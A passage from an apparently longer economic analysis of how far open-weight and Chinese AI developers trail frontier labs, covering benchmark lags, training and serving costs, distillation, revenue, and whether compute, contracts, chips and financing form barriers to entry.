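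On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. A 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so V4 would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about as capable as models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between those results and CAISI's. V4 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench is private, and developers can't train for questions they have never seen. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results.

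*How far behind are open models*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

How far Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, trails closed models depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis's index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models.

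The newest figures are for narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index. It also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

| Measurement | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 |
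| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Developers with smaller budgets seem to trail the leaders by about six months, and perhaps by two more months on work that benchmarks don't cover. The lag shows no clear sign of shrinking. The leaders have also moved quickly since Epoch AI's general figure in May. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 15 points more than April's best model.

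Z.ai has come within six months of the leaders, much closer than its budget would suggest. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, roughly 37 times the $216 million that Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls fourfold a year, that difference should put Z.ai 2.6 years behind. Even at 13-fold, the highest rate considered earlier, it should be 1.4 years behind. The comparison is crude, because Z.ai's budget has grown since and OpenAI spreads its research over many products. Still, better methods and chips alone probably don't explain why the gap is so small.

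### What the small budgets bought

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a direct comparison of final runs. The costs below use the earlier rate of $1.87 per 10¹⁸ operations.

| Model | Released | Operations | Approximate cost | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $940 million | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 146.5 |
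| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months with about 1/86 of the compute. The comparison favors Kimi K2.5, because GPT-5 also needed far less compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI also labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) suggests that leading Chinese models cost roughly a tenth as much to train as their rivals. None of these figures includes the experiments run to develop the models.

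DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, was the first of these companies to alarm the leaders. It released V3 in December 2024 after a final run costing about $5.6 million, and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, at about a thirtieth of the price. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was narrowest around then. The $6 million often quoted as the cost of training R1, including by Fortune (2026), is roughly the cost of V3's final run. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

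DeepSeek is no longer a small company by most standards. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that investors value DeepSeek at $74 billion and that it is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai.

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the American leaders. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

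K3 did much worse when governments tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required attacking a web browser's code, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on about 20. These tests cover only hacking, a skill in which the leaders had just made unusually large gains.

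Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet CAISI thought its GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. By then the company had access to much more money, because its market value had risen from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion by July. MiniMax has been better at attracting customers than at setting records. In July 2026 it was one of five Chinese developers whose models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

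### Large companies that started late

Two of the other developers in that top five, Tencent and Xiaomi, are large companies that entered late. They can pay for training out of profits from games or phones, and they already have hundreds of millions of users. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the newest Chinese entrants to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games all deciding to build language models from scratch. The success of Tencent and Xiaomi shows that a latecomer with plenty of money can catch up, but it doesn't show that a developer with a small budget can.

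Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1, 2026, and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests, so despite its money, Amazon doesn't yet lead even among developers of open-weight models.

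Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, is harder to classify by budget. It has no other business to pay for its training, but it raised €1.7 billion in a single round in 2025, many times what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters.

### Three that gave up

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were among the best-funded American newcomers of 2022 and 2023. They raised about $2 billion between them, and in 2024 all three stopped trying to train leading models.

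Inflection came closest to the frontier. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and released Inflection-2.5 the following March, saying that the model nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid the company a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection's problem was commercial. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users by the company's count, far fewer than ChatGPT, and most of them paid nothing. Inflection had a high F and a low Q, and its next model would have cost more.

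Adept, which was building software agents, had raised about $415 million when Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues in June 2024. Adept said in its announcement that its original plan would have required it to devote a lot of attention to raising money for its models, and it decided instead to build agents with the technology it had.

Character.AI did have an audience, about 20 million people a month, who used it to talk to fictional characters. In August 2024 Google hired back its two founders, both former Google researchers, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. The company said it would make more use of other developers' models, since many more were now available. Cheap and open models had removed much of the reason to train its own. (It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were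 minors.)

Inflection stopped training models because it had too few paying customers, Adept because it couldn't pay for the next round of training without constant fundraising, and Character.AI because it no longer needed to train its own. None of them stopped because it couldn't build a decent model, and in each case a much larger company was ready to pay to hire its staff. The followers that survived had patient backers or could raise money on the stock market, so looking only at DeepSeek and Moonshot makes catching up seem easier than it is.

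### Why following costs less than leading

A follower knows things that the leader had to pay to find out. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens: ideas spread through papers and rumours, competitors study how a model behaves to work out how its developer built it, and sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. After OpenAI showed that o1 improved when it reasoned for longer, other developers could concentrate on that approach without wondering whether it would work. DeepSeek then published its recipe for R1, which everyone else could use.

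Followers can go further through distillation, which means training a model on the leader's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. They report no reply from MiniMax. Anthropic competes with MiniMax, and outsiders can't check its count.

Thirteen million exchanges would cost about $550,000 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, assuming each had a prompt of 9,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. MiniMax's research compute for a year cost more than 250 times as much. The answers would total 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. A follower therefore still has to do its own pre-training, and distillation mainly replaces the expensive later work of teaching a model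 to reason, write code and use tools.

The leaders try to prevent other developers from harvesting their models' answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. The chairmen, both Republicans, call the result "stolen intelligence". Their conclusions rest partly on classified briefings. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), an earlier report, refers to "industrial-scale fraud".

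In China, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes industry experts who call the House inquiry politically driven. Their criticism responds to the lawmakers' questions about American users of Chinese models but does not address the charge of distillation.

Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, according to tests by Andon Labs, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the web is full of text that Claude wrote. A fair test would be to see how far the followers fall behind if the leaders manage to block their accounts. Distillation can't teach a follower's model skills that the leader's model lacks, and it can't start until the leader releases a model to copy.

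The evidence from research budgets is also inconclusive. MiniMax's spending fits the idea that followers can skip experiments and put a larger share of their research compute into final runs, but Z.ai's doesn't.

Even with more companies, the share would be a poor test, because a follower may save on its final runs as well as on its experiments. If both cost a tenth of what they cost the leader, the share is the same even though the follower has caught up for a tenth of the money. Absolute amounts are a little more informative. Excluding final runs, MiniMax spent about $110 million on research compute and Z.ai about $190 million, while OpenAI spent $4.5 billion. Followers may need fewer experiments, but a simpler explanation is that they couldn't afford more and had to accept a worse model.

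### Who uses the followers' models?

For many businesses, a model that is six months old is good enough. In July 2026, 6.1% of American businesses that spent money on AI paid for services offering open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). These figures leave out companies that run the models on their own or rented machines, which may outnumber those that pay for such services.

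The House report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, examines three such companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

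The chairmen conclude that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model combines all three. They fear a repeat of Huawei, whose network equipment spread through rural America before Congress paid $5 billion to replace it. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one of its models that is embedded in a larger system. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the report presents the three companies as illustrations, so the report can't show how common their choices are.

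Amazon's figures for Ergo can show when a cheaper, weaker model makes sense. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents, and each failed task costs f dollars to find and put right. The expected cost per task is then

- Opus 5.5: $1 + 0.15f
- Ergo: $0.10 + 0.35f

The two models cost the same when f, the cost of a failure, is $4.50. If automatic tests catch a failure for a few cents, Ergo is far cheaper. The customer can also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus, for an average of 45 cents. If an engineer has to spend half an hour on each failure, Opus is the better buy even at ten times the price. Failures on summaries and routine questions usually cost less than $4.50, which fits Airbnb's use of Qwen.

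Followers also compete with the leaders' own cheap models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The price advantage looks much larger in comparisons with the leaders' best models. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Rhodium Group that put the cost of a standard task at $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on Claude's top tier.

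### Who gets paid?

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. The main weakness of the open-weight business is that a follower can get its models widely used and earn very little from them.

A study by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu finds that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do (summarised in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

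| Company | Annualised revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

Some of these figures are rough, such as Rhodium Group's estimate of only $500 million for DeepSeek. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out much of what AI contributes to the companies' advertising and cloud businesses.

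The study's best example is GLM-5.3 Flash, which 张 describes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter at half price and released its weights on August 26, 2026. Other companies began serving it within hours. Z.ai had 12 competitors a day later and 26 by September 15, eight of which charged less. Its share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Use of the model grew by 17% over the same period, but the number of tokens Z.ai served fell by 70%.

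Those competitors only have to recover c, the serving cost, while Z.ai also has to recover F. It can't do that for long at a price that anyone with suitable chips can undercut. DeepSeek has the same problem. The study estimates that only about 8% of customer spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek makes an estimated margin of 70% to 80% on sales of V4 because it serves its models very efficiently. Z.ai's margin on access to its models was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, up from 18.9% in 2025.

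Other sources of revenue also have limits. MiniMax's consumer apps had almost 28 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 6% paid, and the gross margin was 4.7%. Z.ai used to earn most of its money by installing models for governments, banks and state-owned companies, at a margin of nearly 49%. That work needs staff for every customer and doesn't get much cheaper with scale, so Z.ai has cut it from 74% of revenue to 14%.

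Some developers are now trying to charge the companies that host their models. Under Kimi K3's licence, a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. 张 cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what the big American cloud companies earn from K3. Z.ai has signed revenue-sharing deals with several cloud companies, including Amazon. It isn't clear whether courts would enforce such licences, because US copyright generally protects only human work, while a model's weights are produced by an automatic process. Moonshot's terms also exempt companies that use K3 internally, so a company like Airbnb would still owe nothing.

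Developers six months behind the leaders can therefore win users, but they do not yet earn enough revenue to pay for their next models. Huxiu reports that MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9% in the first half of 2026 and spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development. Its gross profit covered about 7% of that spending, whereas Anthropic's gross profit exceeded its research and development spending in the same period. Investors cover such shortfalls. Z.ai has raised over 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, since its listing began, and Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* (2026) concludes that further expansion by Chinese AI companies probably depends on the stock market.

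## Which of an entrant's costs are barriers to entry?

Economists have argued since the 1950s about what counts as a barrier to entry, and the cost of training a model is a barrier under some of their definitions but not others.

Joe Bain (1956), in *Barriers to New Competition*, defined a barrier as any advantage that lets established firms charge more than their costs for years without attracting new competitors. He counted economies of scale as one. George Stigler (1968), in *The Organization of Industry*, defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that a newcomer has to pay and established firms do not. By that test, an expensive factory is not a barrier if it costs every firm the same.

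William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig (1982), in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure*, asked what a newcomer would lose if it entered a market and then had to leave. An airline needs a plane to fly a route, and the plane costs the same however few passengers it carries. If the route loses money, the airline can use the plane on another route, so the cost is fixed but not sunk. Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can leave without loss. Even a single established firm in such a market has to keep its price near its average cost, because a higher price would attract a rival that could take its customers and leave again once the price fell.

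Suppose a developer spends $500 million training a model and serves 10 billion sessions with it at 2 cents each, for an average cost of 7 cents per session. A newcomer that trained an equal model and won half of those sessions would have an average cost of 12 cents, so the established developer can charge almost 12 cents without attracting entrants. The training cost is therefore a barrier to entry in Bain's sense, but not in Stigler's, because the established developer had to pay the $500 million too.

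Under the third approach, the answer depends on whether the newcomer can get its money back. If it could hire an equally good model by the month, for fees that came to $500 million over the same period, it could offer sessions at 11 cents, take all the customers, and stop paying the fees when the established developer cut prices. The established developer could keep it out only by charging 7 cents. But if the newcomer has to spend the $500 million in advance and can't recover it, it will stay out if it expects the established developer to respond by charging just over 2 cents. The established developer can charge that little because it can't recover its own training money either, and any price above the serving cost is better than losing the customer.

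The odds a newcomer needs can be worked out. If it would gain G from a successful entry and could recover a share s of its cost F after a failed one, entry pays when the chance of success is greater than

(1 − s)F ÷ [(1 − s)F + G]

If F is $500 million and G is $300 million, a newcomer that would recover none of F if it failed needs a 62.5% chance of success to break even, while one that would recover 80% of F needs a 25% chance.

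Hosting open-weight models is close to a contestable market. The 26 companies that soon competed with Z.ai to serve GLM-5.3 Flash paid nothing to train it, and they could use the same chips for a different model the next day.

### What a failed entrant gets back

A developer that gives up before its final training run can stop renting chips, if its contract allows. After the run, the money is spent and the developer has only the model. It could sell or license the model, but a buyer wouldn't pay much more than the cost of training an equal one. If that cost falls fourfold a year, a $500 million model is worth at most $250 million after six months and $125 million after a year. It is probably worth less, because the best open-weight models trail the leaders by about six months, and few companies would pay for a model if they could download an equally good one.

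Inflection recovered some of its money by licensing its models to Microsoft, but Microsoft was hiring most of Inflection's staff at the same time, so the payment is a poor guide to what the models were worth.

A model's short life also weakens the established developer. In the example, it can fight off a newcomer by charging just over 2 cents, but only until its model goes out of date. To stay in the market it must then spend another $500 million, which is worthwhile only if it expects to charge at least 7 cents. Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey (1980), in *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers*, showed that equipment deters rivals only as long as it lasts, and that a firm can keep rivals out by replacing its equipment before it wears out. Developers that release a new model every few months may deter entrants in the same way, although competition with each other is reason enough to release models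 that often.

Data centres hold their value much better, at least for now. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports SpaceX's explanation that the deal lets it earn money from capacity it wasn't using.

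Anthropic's rent of $15 billion a year looks high compared with the cost of Colossus 1 and its chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If it uses as much electricity per H100 equivalent as OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025, it draws about a third of a gigawatt, and a site of that size would cost around $13 billion. Part of the rent pays for space in Colossus 2, but SpaceX still seems likely to recover the cost of Colossus 1 quickly if Anthropic stays.

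Anthropic may not remain SpaceX's tenant. Either company can end the two agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods run out, in January and March 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX also found a tenant during a shortage. The companies most likely to want a failed developer's data centre are other AI developers, and if demand for AI fell, they would have spare chips of their own. So the spending is hardest to recover when a newcomer is most likely to fail.

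### Experiments, staff and training data

Spending on experiments is almost entirely sunk. Experiments usually cost several times as much as the final run, and a failed one yields only the knowledge that an idea doesn't work. Stigler wouldn't have called this spending a barrier, because the leaders paid for experiments too. A developer six months behind the leaders can avoid many experiments by reading papers and studying released models. But a developer at the frontier has nobody to copy, and the leaders keep their best methods secret.

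Salaries are easier to escape, since a company stops paying them when it closes, but the best researchers are expensive to hire. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered researchers enormous pay packages. The leaders can afford to match such offers. In May 2026, Anthropic was earning about $14 million a year per employee, and OpenAI about $6.5 million. A newcomer with no revenue has to offer shares instead, which are attractive only if people believe it will succeed.

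Good training data can replace a lot of compute. In the experiments that retrained GPT-2, better text alone made training 12 times more efficient. Much of that text came from the public web, where newcomers can collect it too. Data would become a barrier in Stigler's sense if websites that the leaders once copied for free began charging everyone who came later. Newcomers lack the leaders' records of how people use their models. Followers have made up for some of this by distilling the leaders' models, so data seems to matter less than experiments or chips.

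### Winning customers

Unlike a newcomer, Google can put a new model in front of a billion people through the Gemini app. Distribution is a barrier in Bain's sense, and partly in Stigler's, because Google built its audience with other products. But an established developer's audience doesn't guarantee that it keeps its lead. OpenAI had far more consumers than Anthropic, but Anthropic passed it in business customers in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic also reached many of its customers through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a newcomer could pay for distribution the same way if those companies agreed to carry its models.

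Switching costs are the trouble and expense a customer faces in changing supplier. They fit Stigler's definition well, because a newcomer has to win customers from existing suppliers, which the first seller in a market never had to do. Switching costs look low for language models. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that frequent outages at Anthropic were pushing some business customers to competitors. Kahn notes that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

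Anthropic is trying to change this by offering lower prices per token to businesses that sign contracts for several years with a minimum spend they can't cancel. By June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. If such contracts became normal, a newcomer would have to wait for them to expire or offer a discount big enough to cover what the customer still owed. For now they protect only a small part of Anthropic's sales.

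### Who has already reserved the chips?

A newcomer that trains a good model also needs chips to serve it, and the leaders have reserved capacity years ahead. Press reports of Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because Anthropic kept signing deals and because the reports count different things. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives the lowest total, followed by Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Kahn and Mowshowitz give higher totals. The last two rows of the table are from Anthropic's amended filings, as reported by Rijo and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

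| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $517 billion | Deals that Anthropic made within 11 months |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and the rest for capacity starting from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | An estimate from the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the filing of November 2 |
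| $900.9 billion | The same, in the filing of November 10 |

Leases explain much of the difference. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. If Forlini's total leaves these out, adding them brings it to between $863 billion and $888 billion, close to the figure in the amended filings. The highest totals are therefore the most complete, but they include money that Anthropic may never have to pay. Of the $895.4 billion, $681.6 billion is firmer, while about $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build, or comes from deals that someone can still cancel.

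Most of this is also a long way off. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and some payments run to 2045. Even so, the first year's payments slightly exceed its annualised revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic owns very little of this capacity, and spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. But renting does not necessarily avoid sunk costs. Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not, so that cost is sunk once it signs the contract. A developer can avoid this commitment by paying more to rent at short notice, as Anthropic did for $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter. Its compute bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter. If the short-term deals caused the whole increase, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion,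 or roughly 50%, more than the same capacity would have cost under long contracts. This estimate is crude because research spending and efficiency also changed that quarter.

A newcomer with no long contracts would pay the higher price for all its compute. This is a barrier in Stigler's sense, because an established developer with older contracts pays less for the same chips. The barrier is currently smaller than it could be, because about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was for short-term capacity.

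Signing long contracts for computing capacity is also harder for a newcomer. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that reserving too much capacity reduces a developer's margins, while reserving too little sends its customers elsewhere. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if growth disappoints. A company already selling $17 billion of services a quarter can justify reserving a lot of chips even on a poor forecast. A newcomer's 10th percentile might be almost no customers, so an equally careful newcomer would reserve very little capacity.

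Reserved capacity can also deter entry by making the threat of a price war credible. Avinash Dixit showed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) that paying for capacity in advance can have this effect. In the example, chips account for most of the 2 cents it costs to serve a session. If the developer has to pay for the chips anyway and some are idle, another session costs it almost nothing, so it can profitably undercut a newcomer that pays 2 cents.

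Anthropic has no idle chips with which to threaten an entrant. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey by Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. During a shortage, the leaders turn away some business that a newcomer could win if it can find chips. The leaders' long contracts would be more of a threat to newcomers if there were a glut of chips.

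### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". The three companies might also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. A newcomer would face the same risks, with fewer customers and less money to bargain with.

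Anthropic has spent years developing software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. It has also started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners build and run data centres for it alone. Few newcomers have the scale to do either.

The chips come from an even smaller group of suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on expanding capacity and that customers were still asking for more.

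Chinese developers also face a legal barrier, the clearest example in this market of a barrier under Stigler's definition. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, with slower links between chips to comply with the first rules, but a year later the government restricted the H800 as well. It has since tightened some rules and relaxed others. American developers have never had to work around these restrictions. The controls raised costs for companies such as DeepSeek but didn't keep those companies out, since the best Chinese models are only about six months behind.

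### Is there enough computing power for a newcomer?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold. It estimated supply by calculating how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as staff at Meta and Apple do, which gave a range of 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

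At those growth rates, demand catches up with supply after

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

| Length of prompt | Supply per second | Demand of 200 million | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | already short |

Whether there is enough computing capacity depends mostly on the kind of work. There is plenty for short questions, but not necessarily for coding agents with very long prompts, and much of the money is in agents. Epoch AI stresses that this assessment is very uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's tokens are, and smaller models keep taking over work that used to need bigger ones. Rents for computing capacity are better evidence of a shortage, and they rose sharply in 2026.

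A shortage of computing power raises everyone's costs, so it isn't automatically a barrier to entry. It becomes one if the leaders hold so much of the world's capacity that a newcomer can't get any, which wasn't the case at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI computing power then in operation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Even with the AI labs at Google and Meta included, the five leading developers probably used less than half.

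A newcomer would need only a small share of the world's AI chips to train a model. A $500 million training run at $2 per chip-hour takes 250 million chip-hours, or about 104,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation, so the run would have used roughly 0.65% of the total while it lasted. Serving a popular model would take more chips, but a newcomer could add them as it gained users.

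The other half of the world's capacity is also in use. Meta uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram, and cloud companies rent theirs to thousands of customers. A newcomer has to outbid these users, some of whom earn a lot from each chip, but it doesn't have to take chips from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The share of computing power available to newcomers may shrink. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow by a third more than the rest of the industry each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the example naive, but its growth rates aren't far-fetched, since OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If those rates continued, a newcomer would find it much harder to rent chips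 in 2030 than in 2026.

### Can a newcomer borrow the money?

Bain counted the need for a lot of capital as a possible barrier to entry. Stigler would have objected that the established firms had to raise capital too, so this need is a barrier only if newcomers pay more for capital.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres, but Anthropic wasn't the borrower. For the chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying.

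Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. Most of that, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also repaid last. At that rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. This is persuasive for Anthropic, especially since its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is less persuasive for newcomers. Broadcom and Google offered guarantees because they expected Anthropic to use large numbers of their chips, and they would be less willing to offer them for a company with no customers.

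Interest matters far more for data centres than for training. Patience notes that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yield about 15%. If a newcomer borrowed $500 million for a training run at that rate rather than at 5.75%, it would pay about $46 million more a year, less than a tenth of the cost of the run. On a $38 billion data centre, the difference would be $3.5 billion a year. (Most newcomers raise money for training by selling shares, so they pay no interest on it, but investors expect a high return for the risk.)

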